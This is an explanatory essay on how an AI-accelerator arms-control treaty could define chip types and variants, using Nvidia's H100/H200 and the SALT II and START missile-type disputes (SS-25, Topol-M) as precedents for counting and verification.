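# Defining new types and variants of AI accelerators for treaty accounting

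## What a declared type is, and what an AI accelerator is made of

An AI accelerator is a finished product built to run AI computations, which consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The usual example is the H100, announced by the American company Nvidia in 2022. If states agreed by treaty to cap their accelerators, they would have to keep records of them by type. A type is a class of items that the parties treat as the same for counting and inspection.

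Chipmakers revise their products constantly, so the parties would also need a rule for changed products. A product that differs enough from every declared type, under the treaty's tests, is a new type and gets its own entry. If a product fails those tests but inspectors can still tell it apart from others of its type, it can be recorded as a variant, a declared subclass of the existing type. American and Soviet negotiators spent years arguing over how different a missile had to be to count as a new type.

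Nvidia's H200 shows why the line between a new type and a variant matters. It has the same compute die as the H100 (a die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer), and Smith (2023), in *NVIDIA at SC23*, found no sign of higher raw computing speed in Nvidia's figures. The H200's memory is faster, though, and holds 141 gigabytes instead of 80. Suppose the treaty counts accelerators in H100-equivalents, which express performance as a multiple of one H100. If the parties define types by die or by computing rate, the H200 is an H100 variant and counts as one. But memory speed limits many uses of accelerators. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* describes clearly better output per chip when a language model generates text, and Nvidia advertises a 1.9-fold gain in running one version of Llama 2, an openly available model. Parties who used that test would call the H200 a new type and count it as 1.9.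 A country with 100,000 H200s would then report 100,000 units under one definition and 190,000 under the other.

Nvidia's naming does not settle whether a memory upgrade creates a new type of accelerator. Smith points out that the company gave the stand-alone accelerator a new model number when it upgraded the memory, but kept the name GH200 for a combined processor that received the same upgrade.

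### What a type does in a treaty

A type can restrict novelty, set each unit's value in the count, and specify what inspectors should find.

A treaty can restrict novelty by allowing each party a fixed number of new types, or none. The definition of a new type then determines how much the parties can still modernize. Such a treaty might let each country keep building H100s but bar it from fielding a successor.

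Fixing a value for each type saves the parties from measuring every unit. Under START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their long-range nuclear forces, each deployed missile counted as carrying the number of warheads attributed to its type, even if it carried fewer. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that under New START, the successor treaty of 2010, the parties counted the warheads actually on each missile. They kept attribution for bombers, at one warhead each, because neither side kept its bombers loaded from day to day, so an actual count would have been zero. Accelerators look more like the bombers, because inspectors could hardly measure the performance of several hundred thousand chips. A treaty that limits total performance would probably have to attribute a value to each type.

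Finally, inspectors need reference measurements to compare an object with. The New START parties exchanged the dimensions of each missile type. They checked these dimensions at exhibitions, where one side displayed an item to the other, and rechecked some during later inspections. Inspectors confirmed an item if its measurements were within three percent of the declared figures, and the negotiators set the threshold for a new type at the same margin.

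A definition that does one of these jobs well can fail at another. If a treaty sets a quota on new types, a low threshold makes it stricter, because even a modest upgrade counts against the quota. If a treaty gives each type an attributed value, the same low threshold makes cheating easier, because a state can make a small change to an old item, claim a new type and ask for a lower value. To guard against easy claims of novelty, the START negotiators set the tests high enough that a new type would take "significant effort, including engineering development and flight-testing", according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*. High tests made types broad, however, so two missiles of one type could differ by more than an inspector would expect. START therefore also obliged the owner to declare a variant when a dimension differed by more than three percent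 but not by enough to meet the new-type tests.

A treaty could define accelerator types by die design or by speed. Inspectors can physically check a die, but Nvidia sells one die under the name H100 at speeds that differ by a fifth. Defining types by speed would give each type the right value, but inspectors would have no physical feature to check.

### From architecture to product name

A maker can change an accelerator at any of seven levels, which differ greatly in how much a change costs and who would notice it.

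A chip's architecture is its general plan, including the kinds of computing unit, the number formats they handle and the way data moves between them and the memory. The H100 uses Nvidia's Hopper architecture. Nvidia (2022) reports that each computing block in Hopper does twice as much matrix arithmetic as its predecessor in the same number formats, and four times as much with a new eight-bit format. Work on this scale takes years, and *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) puts the cost of a new chip design at hundreds of millions of dollars. Makers of commercial chips usually publish details of the architecture because programmers need them. A government that built chips for its own use would not have that reason to publish.

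Engineers next turn the architecture into the layout of a particular die. The H100's die, the GH100, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters. From the finished layout the foundry, a factory that makes chips under contract, produces masks, which are patterned plates that each shape one layer of the wafer. SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos* counts about 81 masks for a five-nanometer process at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes the H100. An advanced mask set costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Wong and colleagues, and the first chips typically come back eight to twelve weeks after the design goes out. Changing a die is therefore slow and expensive, which is a reason to use a die change as a test for a new type. But the die in a working machine sits under a cooler, so an inspector would have to take hardware out of service to measure it.

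A stepping is a numbered revision of a die design, made by changing some or all of its masks. Engineers label the first silicon A0. Going from A0 to A1 typically means a small change to the metal wiring layers to fix a bug. Going from A0 to B0 means repeating the whole design flow and usually paying for a full new mask set. Wong and colleagues add that A0 rarely reaches production, so an ordinary accelerator is already a revised design when it goes on sale. If parties declared every stepping a new type, they would have to record many types that differ only by routine fixes.

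In August 2024, for example, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, disclosed a change to the mask of Blackwell, the architecture after Hopper, to raise the yield, the share of dies that work (The Next Platform, 2024; Fortune, 2024). The chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that the chip had needed no functional changes, according to Quartz. Investors knew of the revision because the company told them. The outside of the card probably gives no hint of it, but someone who can log in to a machine may see a little more. Exxact's *3 basic ways to check NVIDIA hardware in Linux* shows a standard command that returns a device number and a revision code such as "a1".

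The maker tests the finished dies, sorts them by quality and sells them with different parts enabled or at different speeds, which is called binning. Some dies run faster than others, and some have faulty parts, which the maker permanently disconnects, or "fuses off". A complete GH100 die has 144 of Nvidia's basic computing blocks. The H100 module for large servers has 132 of them enabled and the plug-in card has 114. In Nvidia's preliminary figures, the card reached four-fifths of the module's speed in matrix arithmetic. Binning costs little, since the maker has to test every die anyway. It is also very hard for an outsider to detect, because the masks and die size are the same, and only a query to the chip or a timed test would reveal how much of it is enabled.

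The die then goes into a package, the sealed unit that holds one or more dies, often with memory. The H200 differs from the H100 at this level. An H100 package has six memory stacks, one of them disabled. For the H200, Nvidia enabled the sixth stack and used a faster generation of memory. This required no new compute die, but Smith expected lower yields because all six stacks have to work. An inspector could remove the cooler and count the stacks, but the count would be the same for both products if the H100's disabled stack is physically present. A package can also hold many compute dies. Wong and colleagues count twelve logic dies in AMD's MI455X, so treaty drafters cannot assume that one die means one accelerator.

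Boards are the easiest part to see. The H100 comes as a module that shares a carrier board with seven others and as a card that fits an ordinary server expansion slot, and the two are easy to tell apart. But a new board costs far less than a new die, so a board reveals little about the accelerator it carries. For example, Nvidia made the H200's carrier boards compatible with the H100's so that server builders could keep their existing designs.

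A product name is easy to change, and one object can have several. Nvidia's (2022) brief for the H100 card lists the product as the H100, the chip as GH100-200, the board as P1010 SKU 200, and the device number, which software reads, as 0x2331. Device numbers can distinguish products that share an architecture. In a driver list that openSUSE publishes, the H200 and the H20, both Hopper products, have different numbers. This would help with honest bookkeeping, but the maker assigns the numbers, so they are not an independent check on the maker or on a government that the maker obeys.

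Missile negotiators had an advantage in defining types because a missile's length and diameter are expensive to change and an inspector can measure both from outside. An accelerator's cooler covers the features that are expensive to change, while the inspector first sees the board and the name, which are cheap to change.

### Two ways to misdeclare

A state can cheat by declaring a new type as an old one or an old type as a new one. Declaring a new type as an old one helps the state when it can declare few new types or when the old type is assigned a low value. A government that has used up its quota of new types might put a better die into the H100 module and keep reporting H100s. Even without a quota, it might report H200s as H100s if the value assigned to the H100 understates the H200's performance.

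Another, milder motive is to avoid the work and exposure that every extra entry brings. Under START, a state that declared a variant of a bomber had to exhibit it to the other side. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* gives this as one of two reasons why the United States declared no variants among its B-52 test bombers. The other was that it had no need to, since test bombers fell under a separate limit. The choice was legal because START left the declaration of bomber variants to the owner. It suggests that a compliant state, left to itself, will prefer fewer entries.

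A state benefits from calling an old item new in the opposite case, when the old type has a high value or a tight limit of its own and a new entry would start lower. The START definitions prevented one form of this. If a state moved a land-based missile type onto submarines, the missile did not count as a new type and kept the number of warheads the treaty had already attributed to it.

A state may also want its items classed as prototypes, meaning items of a new type still in testing, because prototypes do not yet count toward the main limits. The START negotiators wanted a state to be free to alter or cancel a missile before it counted, and they let the exemption run for up to twenty flight tests. A flight test uses up the missile, which helps keep such an exemption small, but an accelerator survives its tests. Ten thousand "prototype" accelerators could train a model for months while their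 owner was still evaluating them. A chip treaty with a prototype exemption would therefore need to cap the number of prototypes or the work they may do.

Some requests for a new entry are honest. If the treaty counts each H100 card at the module's value, a state with 100,000 cards uses 100,000 units of its allowance but gets the performance of about 80,000 modules, so it has a good reason to ask for a separate, lower entry. But the card also has an adjustable power limit, which Nvidia lists as 200 to 350 watts in normal mode. A state could lower the limit, show inspectors a slower card, obtain the lower value, and raise the limit after they left. Restoring the blocks that Nvidia fused off would be much harder, so the parties could reasonably give credit for the missing blocks but not for the power setting.

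## The SS-25 and the five percent rule of SALT II

The American-Soviet *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, known as SALT II, was the treaty on long-range missiles that preceded START. It too had a rule about new types, but unlike START, it gave inspectors no right to measure missiles in person. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Vienna in June 1979. The US Senate never ratified it, but both governments promised to observe it. From 1983 they argued over whether the Soviet Union had broken it by testing a missile that Americans called the SS-25. Soviet officials described the missile as a modernized SS-13, a 1960s design. American officials said it was a new type, and the Soviet Union had already used its allowance of one.

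### What made a missile new

Article IV(9) barred each side from flight-testing or deploying new types of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), except for one new type of light ICBM each. Neither the launch-weight nor the throw-weight of a light ICBM could exceed that of the heaviest light ICBM in service on the day the treaty was signed. Throw-weight is the weight a missile can deliver, including the reentry vehicles (the shells that carry the warheads down through the atmosphere), the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

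SALT II counted an ICBM as new if it differed in any one of six respects from those tested by May 1, 1979. Any change in the number of stages, or in whether a stage burned liquid or solid propellant, made the missile new. Its length, largest diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight could each differ by up to five percent, so a missile twenty meters long could gain or lose a meter and remain the same type. Because the comparison was always with missiles tested by May 1979, a state could not exceed the five percent limit through a series of smaller changes.

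The list omits guidance, accuracy, range and launcher type, so under this paragraph a state could put a much more accurate missile on a truck instead of in a silo and still call it the old type. The negotiators also didn't tie a modernized missile to a particular predecessor, so the owner could pick any old type that matched it on all six counts. SALT II had no category like START's variants for ICBMs that fell between old and new types, so a missile that grew by four percent needed no declaration.

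The treaty exempted a missile from counting as a new type if its weight fell by more than five percent because it carried fewer warheads or decoys than its type had carried in earlier tests. The missile could also carry less propellant, but only if its payload was lighter too and these removals accounted for the whole decrease. Without this exemption, a state that took warheads off its missiles would have had to use up its one permitted new type. The parties made no matching exemption for increases in weight.

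The permitted new type needed different rules because engineers change a missile as they test it. The number of stages and the kinds of propellant could not change after the first launch. The four measured values could change until the 25th launch, or until the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. After that, the missile had to stay within five percent of the values set by that launch. To stop a state from testing several quite different missiles before the cut-off, the parties also agreed that values from the last twelve of those launches could differ from one another by no more than ten percent. The owner had to tell the other side the dates of the first launch and of the launch that fixed the values.

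So the new type had a baseline, the set of values against which the parties would measure later changes, and both sides would know which flights established it. The treaty provided nothing comparable for the old types. Article IV records the largest number of warheads tested on each type with several independently aimed warheads, such as ten for the Soviet RS-20, but it gives no length, diameter or weight for any missile. The legal baseline for an old type was the missile's actual dimensions and weight, whether or not the other side knew them.

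Separate rules covered warheads. A type tested by May 1979 could not carry more of them than it had carried in tests. If it had a single warhead and a device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle had to weigh at least half the throw-weight. John Pike and Jonathan Rich explain this weight rule in *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), an analysis in the Public Interest Report of the Federation of American Scientists, a lobbying group of scientists and engineers. On most American and Soviet missiles, the warheads in their reentry vehicles made up about half the throw-weight, and the releasing device, guidance, propellant and decoys made up the rest. A single warhead that weighed much less than half would suggest spare capacity, which the owner might later fill with more warheads.

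### How the parties arrived at five percent

Carter's negotiators started with a much stricter proposal, a ban on every modification of an ICBM, including new guidance systems and new reentry vehicles. Soviet negotiators opposed it, as did the US Defense Department, which was planning modifications of its own, including maneuverable reentry vehicles. Verification was also a problem. The United States observed Soviet missiles with aerial photography and remote sensors, and according to Pike and Rich, it became clear that these would have trouble detecting changes smaller than five percent. In 1978 the delegations agreed on the substance of the rule.

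The threshold therefore reflected what the instruments could detect and had little to do with how much a change would matter in a war. One senior American official acknowledged that the Soviets would be free to make "endless, elegant modifications within a strict set of parameters". The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) reported that Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the talks, later called the restriction on new types only "a gesture" toward the limits on quality that his government had wanted.

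The two sides haggled as much over the number of exceptions as over the percentage. The Americans first proposed no new types at all, then one new type with multiple warheads, which would have let them build their planned MX missile. The Soviets wanted to limit the exception to a single-warhead missile, which would have protected a replacement for their aging SS-11 and stopped the MX. They later offered to accept a total ban on new types, but by then the Americans no longer wanted one. The two sides settled on one new type of light missile each, with either one warhead or several.

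After the delegations had agreed on five percent, the Soviet side suddenly suggested that the limits should apply only to growth. A small new missile could then have passed as a reduced version of a much bigger one, as long as its stages and propellant matched. American analysts suspected that the Soviets wanted room for a medium-sized missile with several warheads, or for a single-warhead successor to the SS-11 or SS-16. The signed text limits both growth and shrinking, apart from the exemption for lighter payloads. Pike and Rich think Soviet planners may have found that room in the SS-13, which most American officials had forgotten.

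The negotiators banned the SS-16 itself instead of applying a percentage rule to it. The SS-16 was a three-stage, solid-fuel ICBM with a poor test record. Its first two stages formed the basis of the SS-20, a shorter-range missile outside the SALT limits, and American officials feared that in a crisis the Soviets could turn their SS-20s into ICBMs by adding a third stage. The Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, which the text identifies by both its Soviet and its American designation. It also promised not to produce the missile's third stage, reentry vehicle or aiming device.

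Naming the missile did not prevent every argument. The Soviets still kept somewhere between 40 and 200 SS-16s from the test program in a warehouse at Plesetsk, their northern test center. In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported that activities there were a "probable violation", but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. Less than a year earlier the Defense Department had told a senator that it did not believe mobile SS-16s were operational at the site. This dispute was about where some missiles were and whether crews could fire them, not whether a given missile was an SS-16. Pike and Rich argue that with more foresight the United States would have named the other Soviet missiles too, and said which of them could be modernized.

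### The dispute

In late October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a missile with multiple warheads, from Plesetsk and told the United States that this was its one new type. On February 8, 1983, it launched a different missile, the SS-25, from the same place. The SS-25 had three stages, burned solid fuel, carried one warhead with an aiming device, and could travel by road. Soviet officials gave no formal explanation at first. When American officials asked, the Soviets said the SS-25 was an allowed modernization of the SS-13.

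The SS-13 was a convenient ancestor because, like the SS-25, it had three stages and used solid fuel. The SS-25 therefore passed both of the all-or-nothing tests, and only the four measured values could make it a new type. The SS-13 was also obscure. The Soviet Union first tested it in 1965, had serious trouble with its guidance and motors, and deployed only 60.

Some American officials said privately in early 1983 that the two missiles differed substantially in size and throw-weight. But after an interagency review, Ronald Reagan said publicly in March that it was "difficult to establish and have hard and fast evidence" of a violation. In a January 1984 report to Congress, his administration called the SS-25 a probable violation of the limit on new types. It made a firmer accusation under the warhead rule, which required the reentry vehicle to weigh at least half as much as the missile's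 throw-weight. American intelligence had reportedly put the figure at 40 to 50 percent.

The two charges depended on different classifications of the SS-25. If the missile was a new type, it broke the limit of one new type. The half-weight rule covered only types tested by May 1979, so it applied only if the SS-25 was an SS-13. In that case the missile broke the half-weight rule, at least on the American estimate. Soviet officials replied that the warhead did weigh more than half, and implied that the test missiles had carried a lighter instrument package in its place.

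The Soviets had two other possible defenses and used neither. The treaty had a looser weight rule for single-warhead missiles without an aiming device, such as the SS-13, and they might have argued that this rule carried over to the SS-25. They could also have called the SS-25 a version of the SS-24, whose measured values were not yet frozen because it had not reached its 25th launch. That would have contradicted their claim that the SS-25 was a version of the SS-13. It would also have violated the ten percent rule if both missiles had flown among the last twelve tests before the freeze.

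In October 1985 the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, confirmed that the Soviets were deploying the SS-25 and called it an "unquestionable violation". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges* reported that the United States had rejected the Soviet argument because the two missiles differed in size, range and propellant. Only size could have counted, because range was not on the treaty's list and the propellant test covered only whether a stage burned liquid or solid fuel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*, Vladimir Lomeiko, a Soviet Foreign Ministry spokesman, answered the next day that no deployment had breached the treaty, but he did not deny that there had been deployments.

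In 1986, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, replied in June that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25. Weinberger said the Soviets had deployed 72 SS-25s by then.

On May 27, 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing SALT II, and in November it exceeded one of the treaty's numerical limits by deploying another bomber with cruise missiles. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, from early 1987, gives a continuing pattern of Soviet noncompliance as the primary reason. That pattern included the SS-25, but also encrypted missile tests and a radar in Siberia. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 anyway.

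### Why neither side could prove its case

The American claim rested on two estimates, either of which could be wrong. Suppose American analysts put the throw-weight of the SS-13 at 100 units and that of the SS-25 at 150. For the Soviet account to hold, the true values had to be within five percent of each other, at 120 and 126, say. The analysts would then have been about a sixth too low on the old missile and about a fifth too high on the new one. Those are big errors in opposite directions, but that is exactly what Akhromeyev said had happened. A later summary by the Federation of American Scientists gives the American claim as twice the SS-13's throw-weight. To explain that gap, the analysts would have to have been more than a quarter too low and more than a third too high, which is much harder to believe.

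Smaller violations would have been nearly impossible to show. If the SS-25 had exceeded its supposed ancestor by eight percent, errors of only two percent in the estimate for each missile could have made it look legal.

The negotiators had chosen five percent because they thought their instruments could detect changes of about that size. That is plausible for a missile under observation at the time, but the rule covered every ICBM tested before May 1979. The Soviets had tested the SS-13 in the mid-1960s, when American surveillance was less effective, and according to Pike and Rich, the United States never obtained complete data on its launch-weight or throw-weight. More flights of the SS-25 would improve the estimate for that missile but not for the SS-13. A treaty on accelerators would face the same problem with old chips that nobody had measured. A missile test also reveals only what the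 missile carried on that flight, which may be less than it could carry. The Soviets could therefore say, without being absurd, that the Americans had the baseline wrong.

The Soviets could also have cleared the matter up by releasing the SS-13's specifications. SALT II did not oblige them to, and the Washington Post reported in 1986 that they would not disclose their weapons' specifications. This refusal is weak evidence against them. A state with a good case could easily have proved it, but Soviet governments were secretive about missiles whether or not they had anything to hide.

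#### Encrypted telemetry

The estimate for the new missile was also uncertain because the Soviets could encrypt telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test. Telemetry usually runs over 40 to 60 channels, which cover such things as speed, acceleration, fuel consumption and the release of warheads. The United States intercepted these signals, and its analysts could work out launch-weight and throw-weight by combining the channels. If the Soviets encrypted the right channels, the analysts had to fall back on radars, satellites, ships and aircraft, which were better at counting missiles than at estimating the weight of their payloads.

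For years American negotiators had orders not to mention telemetry, because the government did not want to reveal what it could intercept. According to The Washington Post, a Soviet negotiator finally opened the subject by using the word himself. The CIA then pressed for a complete ban on encrypting telemetry. The Carter administration decided not to seek one, because it would have restricted American tests too and the negotiators thought the Soviets would never accept it. The parties agreed to prohibit encryption only when it "impedes verification" of the treaty.

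Two Soviet tests had already shown how much would depend on those words. On July 29 and December 21, 1978, the Soviets heavily encrypted the data from SS-18 flights, for the first time including information that the Americans needed to estimate throw-weight. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent a note saying that encryption had impeded verification on both dates. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, accepted the note, but his government would not directly acknowledge that such encryption would break the treaty in future. According to the staff report sent to the Senate with SALT II, the parties had no agreed criteria for when encryption impeded verification. Paul Warnke and other American negotiators were comfortable with that because they expected to settle any doubts in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides discussed compliance.

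From about 1981 the Soviets encrypted much more of their telemetry. Pike and Rich cite reports of anything from 30 to 98 percent, and officials told the Post that the practice was most extensive on the SS-25. Earle thought the Soviets stepped it up once the United States had made clear that it would not ratify the treaty. The timing fits his view, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the Soviets had new missiles to hide. Encryption could have concealed an illegal throw-weight, but it could just as well have concealed the missile's accuracy, which SALT II did not limit.

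When American officials complained in 1983, Soviet officials reportedly offered to discuss the matter if the United States would say which channels it needed. The Americans answered that the Soviets already knew. Pike and Rich thought this was a mistake, because if the Soviets were already encrypting the important channels, they evidently knew which ones mattered, and a list would reveal little. That seems right for the encrypted channels, but a complete list would also have included any useful unencrypted ones, and Soviet engineers would have learned something from those. Either way, the Americans could not show that encryption was impeding verification without explaining how they verified.

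### Two verdicts on the same missile

Pike and Rich concluded in March 1984 that nobody had proved a violation of the limit on new types. The Soviets had flown the SS-25 only four or five times, and American ships near the impact area had reportedly been out of operation for at least one of those flights. The data on the SS-13 were also incomplete. Pike and Rich wrote that the SS-25 could not count as a violation without conclusive evidence of a difference above five percent. But they did not find the Soviet story very believable, because they expected a missile tested in 1983 to differ significantly from one developed in the mid-1960s. They accepted that from the American point of view the Soviets had violated at least the spirit of the limit, and thought the American complaint about encryption was probably justified.

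On the warhead rule, they argued that even a real violation would have mattered little. If the reentry vehicle made up 40 percent of the throw-weight and the other equipment about half, only about a tenth was left, far too little for a second warhead of the same weight. They added that many American officials and analysts wanted the Soviets to move toward mobile, single-warhead missiles, because these were harder to destroy and less threatening. The White House was more concerned about the missile's potential. In its 1987 directive, it expected the Soviets to test a new version of the SS-25 within three years that might carry multiple warheads.

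The Reagan administration called the violation "probable" in January 1984 and "unquestionable" in October 1985. In December 1985 it told Congress that the Soviet Union had violated SALT II, among other agreements. Better evidence may explain some of this change, since there had been time for more flights and officials had intelligence that outsiders could not see. But the public case never went much beyond the figure of 50 percent. In the 1987 directive, the administration treated the illegal new type as established and gave no measurements, while also complaining that "almost total encryption" of telemetry had impeded American attempts to verify key provisions. Both statements can be true if the gap was large, because a rough estimate is enough to show a difference of half, but they would be hard to reconcile if the gap was near five percent.

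The same administration also had trouble estimating the size of Soviet nuclear tests from a distance. It charged that the Soviet Union had probably tested weapons above the 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, based on seismic signals and a formula derived from the Nevada test site. In 1984 Pike and Rich reported that many seismologists thought the formula overstated the size of Soviet explosions because the rock at the Soviet site was different. David Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on nuclear testing at the State Department in 1987, recalls that the agencies split three to three and that Reagan broke the tie in favor of a "likely" violation. In 1988 the two countries measured explosions at the Soviet site, and according to Hafemeister, the United States withdrew the charge in 1990 in *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

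That episode is a reason for caution about the SS-25 as well. In both cases American officials applied a numerical limit to something they could observe only remotely, and the uncertainty lay in the reference they compared it with. Someone eventually took measurements at the Soviet test site, but SALT II gave no American inspector the right to measure an SS-13.

### Separate entries under START

The two governments had exchanged data on their missiles by the time they signed START in July 1991. The *START I Treaty* lists the SS-13 and the SS-25, under the Soviet designations RS-12 and RS-12M, as separate existing types. The Soviet Union had thus stopped counting the SS-25 as a modernized SS-13.

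Listing the SS-25 and SS-13 separately was not quite an admission that the SS-25 had been a new type under SALT II, because START had its own tests for new types. Nor do the separate entries show how much the missiles differed. The parties also had a practical reason to list them separately, because START set a separate limit of 1,100 on warheads carried by mobile ICBMs, and the treaty lists the SS-25, but not the SS-13, as a type for mobile launchers.

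Throw-weight is the more telling part of START's data exchange. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that including a figure did not normally mean the other side accepted it. The initial throw-weights of existing types were an exception, which the parties treated as agreed and recorded to the nearest 50 kilograms. For a payload of one metric ton, rounding could shift each figure by up to 2.5 percent, so the data would have been too coarse for a borderline case under SALT II but easily precise enough to show a 50 percent difference.

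The United States therefore had the agreed throw-weights when it reported to Congress on treaty compliance in March 1993, and Hafemeister notes that the report still listed the SS-25 as a violation. This is modest evidence that the Americans had been right about the throw-weight. They had dropped the nuclear testing charge when measurements contradicted it, and if the agreed throw-weights had put the SS-13 and the SS-25 within five percent of each other, the Russians would have had good grounds to ask them to drop this charge too. However, Hafemeister accused the report of poor scholarship and omissions, so American officials may have repeated the old charge without checking it.

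## Topol-M and the RS-24 under START and New START

In 1991, START gave the SS-25, known in Russia as Topol, an entry of its own. Russia then developed a successor, Topol-M, and declared it a variant of the same type. In May 2007 Russia tested the RS-24 and presented it as a new missile, though to outside analysts it looked like a Topol-M with several warheads instead of one. This raised the suspicion that the RS-24 was really an old missile, the reverse of the 1980s dispute in which American officials argued that a supposedly old Soviet missile was really new.

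### START's tests for a new type

Under START, an ICBM was a new type if it differed from every type already declared in at least one of these respects:

- the number of stages;
- the propellant of any stage, liquid or solid;
- launch weight, by 10 percent or more;
- the length of the first stage, or of the assembled missile without its front section (the nose, which holds the warheads), by 10 percent or more;
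- the diameter of the first stage, by 5 percent or more;
- throw-weight, by an increase of 21 percent or more, together with a change of 5 percent or more in the length of the first stage.

A missile could qualify as a new type by passing a different test against each earlier type. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* notes that it could differ from one in the number of stages, from another in propellant and from a third in diameter.

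These tests were much harder to meet than SALT II's, under which a change of more than five percent in any of four measurements made a missile a new type. The incentives had also changed, because SALT II restricted new types, while START allowed them and gave each one a fresh warhead count. According to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, an existing type had the number of warheads specified in the data exchange, while a new type received the largest number of reentry vehicles that its owner had tested on it. The negotiators meant the high thresholds to require real engineering work and flight tests, and this kept a state from escaping an inconvenient count at will.

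They also set a minimum for the fresh count, so that a state could not test a missile with two warheads and later load it with six. The owner took 40 percent of the throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on the missile, and rounded down. A throw-weight of 1,210 kilograms and 100-kilogram reentry vehicles give 4.84, so the missile would have counted as carrying at least four warheads even if its owner had tested it with two. The rule did not automatically apply to a multiple-warhead front section "of a fundamentally new design". The negotiators listed only what would not qualify as such a design, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, and left actual cases to the joint commission that handled disputes.

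START counted a section of a missile as a stage only if its engine could add more than 1,000 meters per second to the payload's speed. This excluded the small maneuvering device that releases the warheads. Otherwise, a state might have turned an old missile into a new type by adding such a device as an extra stage.

But a state could pass the stage test with mostly old hardware. The American STARS research booster used the first two stages of the Polaris A-3, an old submarine missile, and added a third-stage motor. It therefore had a different number of stages from the Polaris, and the two governments agreed that START did not apply to it. A new type also did not have to be recent. The American Titan II and the Soviet SS-9, both from the 1960s, were not on START's lists because their owners planned to use them only for space launches. If either government had tested one with a reentry vehicle,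 that missile would have become a new type.

#### Why throw-weight needed a second change

A change in throw-weight did not by itself make a missile a new type, because throw-weight depends partly on how the owner flies the missile, which can carry more over a shorter distance. The figure also depends on how the parties calculate it. Late in the START talks, the Soviet side insisted on a method for the SS-N-23, a submarine missile, that differed from the one the Americans had expected. The Americans accepted the declared figure but reserved the right to contest the throw-weight of any new type with a similar design. A change in the length of the first stage was easier to check than a change in throw-weight.

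Both changes had to be relative to the same earlier type. Suppose type A has a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and a first stage 8 meters long, and type B has a throw-weight of 1,210 kilograms and a first stage 7.5 meters long. A missile with A's first stage and B's throw-weight would have 21 percent more throw-weight than A and a first stage almost 7 percent longer than B's. But it would only combine values from two existing types, so START did not let it qualify as a new type this way.

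The negotiators required any missile that qualified as a new type by its increase in throw-weight over the SS-25 to demonstrate that throw-weight on a flight of at least 11,000 kilometers. Other new ICBMs could be tested at 10,000 kilometers if they could not reach 11,000. The Soviets had already flown the SS-25 more than 10,000 kilometers with its greatest demonstrated throw-weight, so if they had tested a successor at 10,000, part of the 21 percent increase could have come from the shorter flight rather than from a better missile.

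START also dealt with the problem that had made the SS-13 argument impossible to settle, by having the parties record the dimensions of each type and keep them in the data exchange even after the owner had retired the missile. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* says the dimensions were kept because inspectors might need to identify a retired missile and the parties might need to compare a new one with it.

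### Topol and Topol-M under three treaties

Russia's declarations under START make it possible to apply the rules of all three treaties to the same two missiles. The throw-weights are approximate, and Russia calculated the launch weights instead of measuring them.

| Characteristic | Topol | Topol-M | Change | New under SALT II if | New under START if | New under New START if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
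| Length without front section | 18.5 m | 17.9 m | −3.2% | over 5% | 10% or more | over 3% |
| Diameter | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | +3.3% | over 5% | 5% or more | over 3% |
| Launch weight | 45.1 t | 47.2 t | +4.7% | over 5% | 10% or more | no test |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,200 kg | +20% | over 5% | 21% more, with a 5% change in first-stage length | no test |

Topol and Topol-M were one type under START. Both have three solid-fuel stages, so only their measurements could have made Topol-M a new type. It came closest on the test that combined first-stage length and throw-weight. Its first stage, measured by START's method, was 6.8 percent shorter than Topol's, which was enough, but its throw-weight was only 20 percent higher, about ten kilograms short of the threshold.

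Topol-M would have counted as a new type under SALT II because its throw-weight changed by 20 percent, four times the permitted amount. Its other three measurements would have been within the treaty's limits. It would also count as new under New START, which has no throw-weight test, because its length and diameter each changed by slightly more than three percent.

The declared differences only narrowly exceed New START's 3 percent thresholds. Three percent of Topol's diameter is 5.4 centimeters, and the declared difference is 6. Three percent of its length is 55.5 centimeters, and the declared difference is 60. If Russia rounded the lengths to the nearest tenth of a meter and the diameters to the nearest centimeter, the true differences could be as small as 2.7 percent in length and 2.8 percent in diameter. A treaty therefore needs to specify whether the test uses declared figures or the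 objects' actual measurements.

#### Several lengths for one missile

The comparison also depends on which length the parties use. Without its front section, Topol-M is 60 centimeters shorter than Topol. In its canister (the tube it is stored in and launched from) and with its front section attached, the mobile Topol-M is 22.3 meters long, the same as Topol. The silo-based Topol-M is 40 centimeters longer.

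Russia declared three lengths for Topol's first stage: 8.1 meters for the complete stage, 7.4 for the new-type test, and 6.5 for a burned-out stage without its nozzle. For Topol-M, the first two figures were 8.04 and 6.9 meters. The complete stage was less than one percent shorter, while the length used for the test fell by almost seven percent. Mistakenly comparing Topol's complete stage with Topol-M's test length would have given a difference of 15 percent, enough to make Topol-M a new type without any change in throw-weight.

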